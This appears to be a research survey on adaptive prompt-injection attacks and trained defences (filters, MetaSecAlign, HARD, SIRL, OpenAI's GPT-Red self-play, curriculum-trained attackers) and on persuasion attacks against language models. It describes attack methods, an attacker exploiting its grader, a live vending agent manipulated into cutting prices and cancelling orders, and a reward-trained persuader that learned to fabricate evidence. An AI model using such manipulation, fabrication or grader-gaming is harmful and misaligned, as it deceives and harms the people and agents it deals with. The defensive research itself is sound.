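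On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat three of the four filters in at least 90% of scenarios. PIGuard was the most resistant, failing in 71% of scenarios, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would block even more legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

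Combining PIGuard with MetaSecAlign slowed the search, raising the median to 93 queries. But the search still succeeded in 64% of scenarios, about the same as the 61% for PIGuard on Llama without MetaSecAlign's training, so the training delayed the attacker without reducing how often it succeeded.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had information about the defence. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

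Data Sentinel's detector was designed with adaptive attackers in mind and trained with a min-max objective, the same general idea that Mądry and colleagues used for images. The reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it in every case and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. As with image classifiers, a min-max objective probably helps only to the extent that the attacks found during training are strong. A later attempt to train language models against a learned attacker, GPT-Red, puts more effort into finding strong attacks.

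### Human attackers

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote texts for an AgentDojo agent to read and watched its reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful texts scored more points, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it worked.

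People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario but the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues think several independent searches would have done considerably better. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

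The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9% in the same scenario without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. The two challenges may have drawn people with different skills, or people may have resubmitted a text that already worked. A company facing determined attackers should care more about whether anyone succeeds at all.

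### Objections to the retest

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attackers' computation, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. But the search attack needed few queries, with a median of 13 to 110 on AgentDojo depending on the model and defence. It usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200 queries. A limit on how often someone may contact an agent would therefore have to be strict to make much difference.

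A more serious objection is that the attackers got better feedback than most outsiders would. Attacks on filters used the detector's confidence score, which showed whether a blocked text had come close to passing. Some of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the probability that the model assigned to the desired output. A seller who only sees the chair-buying agent's replies would probably need more attempts. People in the contest succeeded in every shared scenario without such scores, but they could watch the agent work, which a real seller usually can't.

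The models are also more than a year old, and the rates may not apply to current ones. GPT-5 Mini was already harder to attack than the others. With the various defences, the search succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of scenarios, and the researchers expected a larger budget to raise these rates. Without a defence, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios and the stored attack in none, so a developer who tested only with the stored attack might have wrongly concluded that the model needed no defence.

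The results also do not rank the twelve defences, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and benchmarks defined success differently. Against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a fixed phrase, while against MetaSecAlign it had to make an agent take harmful actions.

Nasr and colleagues also left out "plan-then-execute" systems, a promising kind of design in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. They skipped these systems because attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, but it suits only some tasks. For example, an agent that haggles has to read the seller's message before it can decide what to do next.

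### Two other defences

Some developers now automate the cycle of finding and fixing failures. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, describe a system called HARD, in which a language model reads records of failed runs and revises the defence. HARD can rewrite the security policy that the agent reads, the rules that block certain actions, or both, but the agent's underlying model stays the same.

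The researchers tested the finished defences on stored attacks that were new to HARD and on two adaptive attacks. In one, an attacking model refines a single prompt using the agent's responses. In the other, it spreads a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, choosing each one based on the agent's actions so far. The table gives attack success rates from the paper's main results, some of which differ from the figures in its text.

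| Attack | No defence | HARD, policy only | HARD, policy and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Stored: instructions in outside content | 20.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Stored: false entries in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Stored: tampered add-on skills | 60.5% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive: refined prompt | 36.1% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
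| Adaptive: goal spread over several requests | 30.9% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

The version with both policy and rules did at least as well as the policy alone on every stored attack, so a developer who looked only at those results would choose it. But it let through more than twice as many of the attacks spread over several requests as the policy alone did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules caught superficial patterns during development, so the policy had fewer failures from which to learn general principles. The refined prompt did not reverse the order, and the difference there is too small to mean much.

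The combined version also protected less well against refined prompts, cutting their success rate by only about a quarter, compared with more than four fifths for the stored harmful requests. Without a defence, both adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the stored requests, so they were probably not very strong. With a more capable attacker, the difference in protection might have been larger.

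*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher resistance to jailbreaks in models trained with a method called SIRL. The method relies on the finding that models' answers have lower entropy when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Entropy is low when a model gives one next word most of the probability, and high when it spreads the probability over many words. SIRL samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those with the lowest average entropy. For harmful requests these are mostly refusals, so the model learns to refuse more consistently without anyone labelling the answers.

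The four models the researchers trained resisted, on average across 20 jailbreak methods, 98.7% to 100% of attempts, which mostly used texts generated on another model. The researchers also tried three existing attack programs that refine their texts by trial and error. The models resisted a gradient-based program in at least 94% of cases and one that rewrites prompts in at least 89%. The third, random search, never succeeded against the two Llama models but succeeded in 11% to 29% of cases against the two Qwen models.

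The gradient-based and rewriting programs optimised their texts directly against each trained model, which is a harder test than replaying stored jailbreaks. But Shen and colleagues don't describe adapting any of the three programs to counter SIRL's training method. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SIRL may be more robust than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but nobody can tell until someone tests it with an attack designed specifically for it.

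## GPT-Red: training models against a learned attacker

Human testers and simple attack programs produce a limited number of attack patterns, and a model trained on a stored collection of them can learn to resist those patterns without resisting much else. In July 2026 OpenAI described the largest attempt so far to replace the stored collection with an attacker that learns, a language model called GPT-Red. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models.

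In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) built the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computation as OpenAI uses on reinforcement learning for a production model, and they call this the largest published training run devoted to safety.

### The training loop

GPT-Red learns by self-play against several defending models that are learning at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

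1. The training program picks a task, the files and messages that go with it, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an e-mail, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send out a secret key.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
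4. Programs and language models check that the attack uses only what a real outsider could control. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The defender carries out its task with the final attack in place.
6. Each side receives a reward based on what the defender did.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Suppose the defender is comparing office-chair suppliers for a company. GPT-Red might control the text of one supplier's web page and try to make the defender forward the company's payment details. GPT-Red could read the buyer's request, but it couldn't alter the search tool or the company's instructions.

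The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal with a valid attack. The defender earns one for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the original task. If the defender stops work at the first odd sentence, neither earns anything. This makes it harder for training to produce a defender that avoids manipulation by refusing to act, like a chair buyer that never makes a deal.

The validity checks matter because attackers also learn to exploit the grading. In one scenario, the defender's instructions banned pictorial symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

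The trial queries in step 3 make the attacker adaptive even before training. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising an attack through successive queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also gets better feedback than most real attackers. Its feedback sometimes includes everything the defender did, and often includes the probabilities the defender gave to each word.

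### Frozen attackers compared with learning ones

Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes close to the title question. They trained a small GPT-5-series model to keep to its system or developer instructions when a less privileged message tries to override them. The attacks came from one of three sources:

- a frozen language model that followed a prompt
- a frozen language model that could also query the defender and refine its attacks
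- an attacker that trained alongside the defender

On attacks held out from training, the defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The second source is the most interesting comparison because its attacker also adapted each text to the defender, but that attacker's general skill stayed the same while the learning attacker's grew. Each time the defender learned to stop a tactic, the learning attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. Its tactics progressed from crude commands to disregard earlier instructions to elaborate forgeries of the defender's own reasoning.

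The test probably favours self-play, though. Four of the six sets of test attacks came from trained attackers, the fifth came from both trained and frozen attackers, and people wrote the sixth for an online game. A defender that practised against a trained attacker had therefore seen attacks more like those in the test. The experiment shows that self-play improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Because all six sets were stored texts, it doesn't show how each defender would fare against a new attacker trained to beat it.

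Academic researchers made a similar comparison a year earlier. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. It improved in safety by a further 17.33% over a defender trained against a fixed attacker, and scored higher on a test of general helpfulness. The tests included attack programs from other research groups, such as PAIR, which refines its prompts over several turns, so they were more independent of the training attacker than most of OpenAI's tests.

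When one model plays both attacker and defender, the two goals can push its weights in opposite directions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead train two separate models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and propose keeping the attacker for later tests. Training can also stall if the defender wins every time, since the attacker then has no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker easier practice first to prevent this.

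Training against an adapting attacker does not always help much. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that trained over several rounds against injections in a simulated web. On tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it, three versions of the attacker made the original agent fail 40% to 46% of the time, and the trained agent still failed 31% to 39% of the time.

### Keeping the attacks varied

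In early GPT-Red runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, just as a Go attacker had little reason to look for other kinds of ring once it had found one that worked. Training the attacker alone against a fixed defender didn't solve this. Those attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves. Liu and colleagues likewise found that an attacker trained alone produced much less varied attacks than one trained in self-play.

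Wallace and colleagues therefore added many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its own weaknesses. To check this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten each defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that GPT-Red had tailored them. This is good evidence that the attacker used more than one trick, but the test didn't measure how much of the range of possible attacks GPT-Red covered.

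Self-play also seems to have avoided the cycling that simple best-response training produces in rock-paper-scissors. In the smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender.

The diversity of the final attacks is less certain. Wallace and colleagues read the attacks and judged them to be diverse. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) consider low diversity a general limitation of attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

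### Results for GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 took no part in the self-play. Its training was therefore closer than the self-play experiment to training on a fixed library of attacks, though a learned attacker generated the library. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also supplied attacks for several previous models.

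Wallace and colleagues tested whether resistance to weaker attacks carried over to stronger ones. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each beat a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and everything involving advanced coding tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on each held-out set, and 89% on the best one. Grading errors mean a perfect score isn't always possible. The resistance did generalise, but a large share of the attacks still worked on the hardest sets.

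The researchers then let GPT-Red attack a series of finished models, using scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised. GPT-Red could query each model and refine its attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports its success rates against the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, the flagship, 3.32% for the cheaper Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the fastest.

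These rates are easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines them as the number of successes divided by the number of queries to the defender, so each exploratory query that fails lowers the rate. If every query had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n queries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0377)ⁿ

That is about 32% for ten queries and 85% for fifty. The actual share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. The rate can't be compared directly with the 84% that OpenAI reports for GPT-Red against the older GPT-5.1, because that figure is a share of scenarios.

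GPT-5.6 also withstood every human-written attack from the competition when the researchers replayed them. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attacks that forge the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capabilities.

Researchers could already learn little about these models from stored attacks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored perfectly in the system card's tests of known attacks that arrive through connected services such as e-mail, but GPT-Red's attacks still succeeded reliably against GPT-5.5.

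GPT-5.6 Sol did only about as well as GPT-5.5 against jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, in a test that OpenAI treats as provisional. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks hidden in images. A manipulative seller would normally work over several turns, so the low injection rates are weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 would handle one.

Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red attack a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

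### The same attacker in training and testing

The biggest weakness in OpenAI's evidence is that GPT-Red supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and was then the main test of its resistance. A low success rate for GPT-Red could mean that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection in general, or that it has learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce.

GPT-Red could revise its texts during the test, but it had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. In the Go experiments, improved versions of KataGo beat the attackers they had practised against but then lost to attackers with further training. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to resume GPT-Red's training against the finished model, or to train a different attacker against it.

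Outsiders can't run the first of these tests, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues note that most developers of adaptive attackers do the same. The only openly available attacker they found rarely succeeds, even against the previous generation of models.

### An independently trained attacker

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) reported the second kind of test. The attacker began as a small open model with 4 billion parameters. It could query the defender and get feedback on whether an attack had worked, but had no access to the defender's weights or word probabilities.

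At first it couldn't learn anything. For each test case, the attacker writes K attacks, and the training method compares those that worked with those that didn't. If each attack has a chance s of working, the chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With ten attacks per group, this is about 89% when s is 20%, 1% when s is 0.1%, and 0% when no attack ever works. The untrained attacker never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, so training directly against them left its success rate at 0%.

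Yin and colleagues solved the problem by training the attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, each harder to attack than the last. The choice of steps was critical. When they began with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker's success rate against Luna within ten attempts was 1.4%. When they skipped Luna, its rate against Terra was 1.6%. A tester using only these attackers would have concluded that both models were almost immune.

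The full sequence gave very different results. The table compares them with OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red. The new attacker's results come from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, coding and everyday tasks.

| Defender | GPT-Red, per query | New attacker, one attempt | New attacker, ten attempts | Did the new attacker train against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% | Yes |
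| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 21.4% | 47.3% | No |

GPT-Red had slightly less success against Luna than against Terra, but the new attacker had far more. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the scenarios differ. But the new attacker had no success in the AgentDyn scenarios before its training, so they were not simply easier. Most likely, Luna's resistance to GPT-Red did not carry over to an attacker that had trained against Luna itself. Luna may also have had less training against GPT-Red's attacks, since OpenAI's announcement mainly discusses Sol.

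The attacker never trained against Sol, so these results don't show how well Sol, the flagship, would resist an attacker trained against it. Training against a specific model can make an attacker much more successful. The attacker from the Terra stage succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 35.5% of cases within ten attempts, and further training against Muse Spark raised this to 82.3%.

### Other tests by outsiders

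The other outside results are mixed. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that have a fixed goal with attacks that steer an agent towards a wrong result close to what the user asked for. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 2.3% of the fixed-goal attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within three attempts, compared with 32.4% of the steering attacks. Only 7.5% of the steering attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, so not all strong models share Sol's weakness. Sol had apparently learned to recognise instructions unrelated to its task much better than instructions that nearly fit it.

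Two studies of GPT-5.5, which had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, seem to disagree:

- In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, stored injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 65.23%. Claude Sonnet 5 had let through more of the stored injections, at 2.05%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded against it on only 30.66% of tasks.
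- *SecPO* (2026) reports a search of up to 800 attempts on AgentDojo that succeeded against GPT-5.5 in only 11.3% of scenarios.

Part of the difference may come from the attacker's goal. In the browsing test, GPT-5.5 was vulnerable in 81% of tasks where the attacker only had to change the agent's answer, compared with 29% where it had to make the agent change something in an application. The studies also used different attackers, so neither figure is a general rate for GPT-5.5.

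*SecPO* mainly presents another form of adversarial training, and its results are among the best for any defence tested with a separate adaptive attacker. The search succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended open model Qwen3.6-27B, and in 8.8% after the training. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $0.88 to $34.90. MetaSecAlign, a training method that failed in the retest of twelve defences, reduced the success rate on the same model only to 78.8%.

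However, a good result against a search may not hold against a trained attacker. SecOPD, a different defence for the same Qwen model, is also meant to resist adaptive attacks. The attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained on OpenAI's models had never practised against SecOPD, but it beat the defence within ten attempts in 87.1% of cases.

GPT-5.6 also seems more robust than OpenAI's older models in outside tests. *Divide and Inject* (2026) describes attacks that split an instruction into fragments for the agent to piece together. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 37.0% of e-mail cases and 0% of Slack cases, compared with 66.7% and 37.0% for GPT-5.1.

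### Can the defender keep up?

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and that human attackers may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries. They also note that their tests leave out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often than in the tests. They hope that each more robust model will be a better training partner for the next attacker, whose attacks will then improve the next model.

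OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as significantly more robust to prompt injection. But the small attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded against GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts in almost half of cases, although it had no previous exposure to that model.

More capable models also make better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from a swarm of language-model agents that search in parallel, share notes and study each other's best attempts. They tested it on Gemini and several open models, giving the attacker goals that were irrelevant to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. All the tested models became much less resistant when more capable models ran the swarm, including some that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The researchers did not test GPT-5.6, but its developers face the same problem, because an outsider can build a new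 attacker from whichever model is strongest at the time.

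## Persuasion: models trained to hold their position

A prompt injection works when a model treats an outsider's text as an order. A persuader instead argues openly for a false answer or a different opinion, which the model may come to accept. Developers have trained models to hold their position under this kind of pressure, but have tested them mostly with stored arguments or with ordinary language models told to be persuasive.

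### How a persuasion test works

In a typical test, Huang, Kwak and An (2026, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*) gave six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hateful language. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answers, using four kinds of appeal: repetition, logic, credibility and emotion. Each model faced up to four arguments in a row. After each one, the researchers asked the original question again and recorded whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable reply. They did this because a model can reject an argument in its written response and still switch its answer. They kept this check out of the conversation, so it couldn't affect later turns.

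Their main score is

robustness = 100 − the percentage of questions on which the model starts out right and is wrong after four arguments

GPT-4o-mini averaged 72% against the four plain appeals, and Llama 3.3, a much larger open model, averaged 22%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored under 4% and usually changed its position after the first argument. Asking the models to state their confidence, which the researchers had expected to help, made them change position sooner.

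Huang and colleagues then trained some of the models on cases where those models had failed. GPT-4o-mini's robustness reached 98.6%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. These results only measure robustness to a prepared set of tactics, since no persuader adjusted its arguments to the retrained models.

Another limitation is that the score counts only changes from right to wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100.

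### Knowing when to give way

The chair-buying agent should not let a seller talk it out of a correct price comparison, but it should change its mind if the seller points out that it forgot to include the delivery charge. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both abilities by giving models three rounds of argument for either the right answer or a wrong one. The first row of the table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, averaged over seven persuasion techniques. The other two rows show imaginary models that start with the same accuracy.

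| Model | Before any argument | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 93.5% | 27.3% |
| Never changes its answer | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| Always gives way | 55.9% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o abandoned about half of its correct answers under misleading arguments, but it also corrected 85% of its wrong ones when the persuader was right. Suppose a share q of persuaders argue for the right answer. GPT-4o's expected accuracy is then

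93.5q + 27.3(1 − q)

This exceeds 55.9% once q is above about 0.43. GPT-4o would do better than a model that ignores everyone when its colleagues are mostly honest, but much worse when they are manipulators, so no fixed level of resistance to persuasion suits both situations.

*Persuasion-balanced training*, which dates from 2024, tries to teach a model to tell the two situations apart. It builds its training data from conversations between models:

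1. Two models answer the same question and discuss it.
2. At each turn, the training program samples several possible replies and continues the conversation from each, so that it branches like a tree.
3. The program checks which branches end in the correct answer. It pairs a reply that tends to lead there with a reply from the same point that doesn't.
4. Training makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

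A model that says Canberra is Australia's capital should keep its answer when its partner says Sydney, but a model that says Sydney should change its answer when its partner says Canberra. Resist-only training leaves out the second kind of case. Since any partner who disagrees in that data is wrong, the model can do well by rejecting every objection, and it then rejects good corrections too. Training only on the second kind makes a model too easy to mislead.

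Balanced training made models more resistant to misinformation and less prone to *flip-flopping*, which means dropping an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" The misinformation came from Farm, a collection of factual questions and persuasive falsehoods introduced in *The Earth is Flat because* (2024). The results show that a model can learn to hold some answers and give up others. Because both tests are fixed, they don't show whether it could still do so against a persuader that had practised on it.

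### Trained Qwen models against eight persuaders

The clearest recent result on trained resistance comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, they trained two open Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to keep their opinions in a debate. They started with 9,566 records of how people with different personalities respond to persuasion, and had GPT-4o add possible reasoning behind each response. The models first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning against a persuader then rewarded them for staying consistent on topics they strongly supported or opposed.

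The researchers tested the models against eight persuaders. The table shows how far each persuader moved a model's opinion on average, before and after training, starting with the one that moved the larger trained model the most. The last row is calculated from the rows above.

| Persuader | 7B, before | 7B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.75 | 1.69 | 2.71 | 2.08 |
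| GPT-4o | 3.33 | 1.83 | 2.65 | 1.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 3.13 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.87 | 1.25 | 4.01 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.83 | 1.33 | 2.84 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.26 | 1.25 | 4.13 | 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.09 | 1.80 | 4.42 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.14 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.32 |
| Average | 3.33 | 1.34 | 3.29 | 1.68 |

Liu and colleagues report that training cut the average shift by 62% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. The first figure should be about 60%, because the smaller model's average before training was 3.33, not the 3.56 they give. Scores on coding and science tests did not fall.

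Training protected the larger model unevenly, cutting its shift by 66% against Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 23% against o4-mini. Before training, Claude had been the most effective persuader against that model and o4-mini one of the least effective, but afterward o4-mini moved it the furthest. Even a manipulator who could only choose among the eight persuaders would have switched from Claude to o4-mini.

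All eight persuaders were general-purpose models, and Liu and colleagues do not report optimising any of them against the trained Qwen models. Some are very capable, and each could respond to what the Qwen model had just written, but none could use one conversation to do better in the next. The training reward also favoured consistency, and the tests did not check whether the Qwen models still accepted good corrections, so some of the improvement may be a general resistance to changing position.

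### Catalogues of tactics

Many persuasion tests start from a taxonomy, a list of tactics that researchers draw from social psychology and earlier studies. A language model then writes an argument or a harmful request using each tactic. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), lists 42 tactics. They class 31 as acceptable, including logical appeals and anchoring, and 11 as misaligned, including false promises, threats, rumours and posing as an authority.

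A taxonomy helps developers notice gaps, and combining 42 tactics with a few hundred topics gives thousands of test texts. But these texts are still a fixed library unless someone chooses them based on how the trained model responds. They also reveal little about how the model handles sequences of tactics. Forty tactics over five turns allow about 100 million sequences, and a model that resists each tactic alone may not resist a flattering question followed by a statistic and then a deadline.

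The average over a catalogue can also hide a weak spot. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini's robustness in the test by Huang and colleagues was 84% against the plain appeals and 80% on average across six variations on them. When its instructions gave it low self-esteem, the figure fell to 65%. The same variation slightly helped Mistral 7B, whose robustness rose from 9% to 11%. (A seller couldn't normally rewrite an agent's instructions, so this particular weakness may matter little in use.)

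### Persuaders that learn

A persuader can use the same tactics adaptively if it chooses among them according to what works on its target. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies such choices, defines a listener's resistance as

resistance = 1 − the persuader's success rate

By this definition, resistance depends on the persuader as well as the listener. A model might have a resistance of 0.9 to a fixed set of manipulators and 0.3 to a persuader that has learned the model's habits, so a score means little without a description of the persuader.

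The simplest way for a manipulator to improve is to write several arguments and send the best. *When collaboration fails* (2026) finds that this makes a misleading model more influential in debates among models. Adding more models, more rounds of debate or a simple warning in the prompt did not reliably counter this. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that searches over rhetorical strategies using feedback from each attempt. The target starts afresh on each attempt, but the persuader keeps its full history. The password attackers also became far more successful once they could see their own history.

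In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to choose and order persuasion tactics based on a target's replies. The attacker got forbidden content from four frozen models more often than the earlier attack methods they compared it with, and different tactics worked on different models.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader for everyday situations such as medical advice and disputes at work. The listener was a frozen language model whose instructions gave it a reason to resist, such as an entrenched belief or a dislike of being pushed. They also instructed it to stop responding to any strategy the persuader repeated more than twice without progress.

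After each reply, the training program put three yes-or-no questions to a discarded copy of the conversation, for example whether the listener was now more open to the proposal. Let B be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions. The persuader's reward for turn t was

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

plus a larger reward at the end that depended mainly on the listener's decision. The persuader therefore learned which turn had changed the listener's position, not just whether the conversation had succeeded.

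The trained persuader, a small model with 4 billion parameters, won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. The best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 25.8%, and a version of the persuader that learned only from the end of each conversation did so in 35.8%. The persuader needed the listener's probabilities only during training, so a manipulator could in principle practise on a downloaded model and then approach the deployed one with ordinary messages.

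The persuader's skill also carried over to listeners it had never encountered. On a smaller set of scenarios, it won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of cases and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. The cyclic attacker in Go, by contrast, did poorly against programs other than KataGo. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that persuaders trained on a variety of simulated listeners learn more robust strategies. If trained persuaders usually generalize this well, a manipulator may not need many conversations with a particular defender.

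### Rewarding persuasion can reward lying

The persuader that Liu, Shen and colleagues trained mostly behaved like a good adviser. It asked an open question in about 80% of its opening messages and later moved on to plans and requests for commitment. Wei and colleagues rewarded a persuader almost entirely for changing a listener's belief and got a less benign result.

The experiment used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three turns. This probability started at 50% for a neutral juror and 10% for a stubborn one. Because the list was fixed, a third model, acting as a judge, could identify claims with no basis in the evidence.

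Before training, the smaller of two prosecutors raised the stubborn juror's probability by 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, it raised that probability by 86 points, but its fabricated claims also rose from about one per game to more than six. It fabricated something in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, while a prosecutor trained against the neutral juror did so in 73% of games. It also misrepresented real evidence more and applied more pressure to adopt a belief. Fabrication also rose in house sales and nutrition advice, two settings where the prosecutors had never trained.

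Logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in belief, so lying was not the only approach that worked. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Penalising the misaligned tactics cut their use by more than half, but the persuaders became less effective, so a manipulator has no reason to add the penalty.

The stubborn juror differed from the neutral one only in its starting belief. It had not been trained to resist persuasion, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would provoke more lies. It does suggest that resistance to fair arguments and familiar tactics may not be enough, because a persuader that has run out of good arguments can still invent evidence.

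### When giving way is a mistake

Scoring a change of mind requires interpretation, whereas a referee can score a game of Go without knowing why a player lost. When the chair-buying agent accepts a more expensive chair after reading a safety report, it has done well if the report is real and badly if the seller forged it. But if the agent couldn't have detected the forgery, it may have reasoned well and still lost money.

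The human standard of robustness from Go could help here. A model would fail only if it gave way when a careful person with the same information would have held firm. But other language models can't be trusted to apply this standard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of single arguments with people's actual changes of mind and found only slight agreement for every model. The models put more weight on relevance to the topic and signs of credibility than people did, and less on novelty and emotional engagement. A catalogue built from human psychology may therefore miss arguments that work unusually well on models.

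Matters of opinion are harder still, because there is no correct answer to hold. A tester can measure how far a stance moved, but not whether it should have moved. The choice of measure also affects the result. Another experiment in the risk report by Liu, Yu and colleagues counted any movement towards the persuader's side as success. The success rates were fairly close, at 83% of conversations for GPT-5.2 and 99% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini moved its listener almost twice as far on average.

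### The missing experiment

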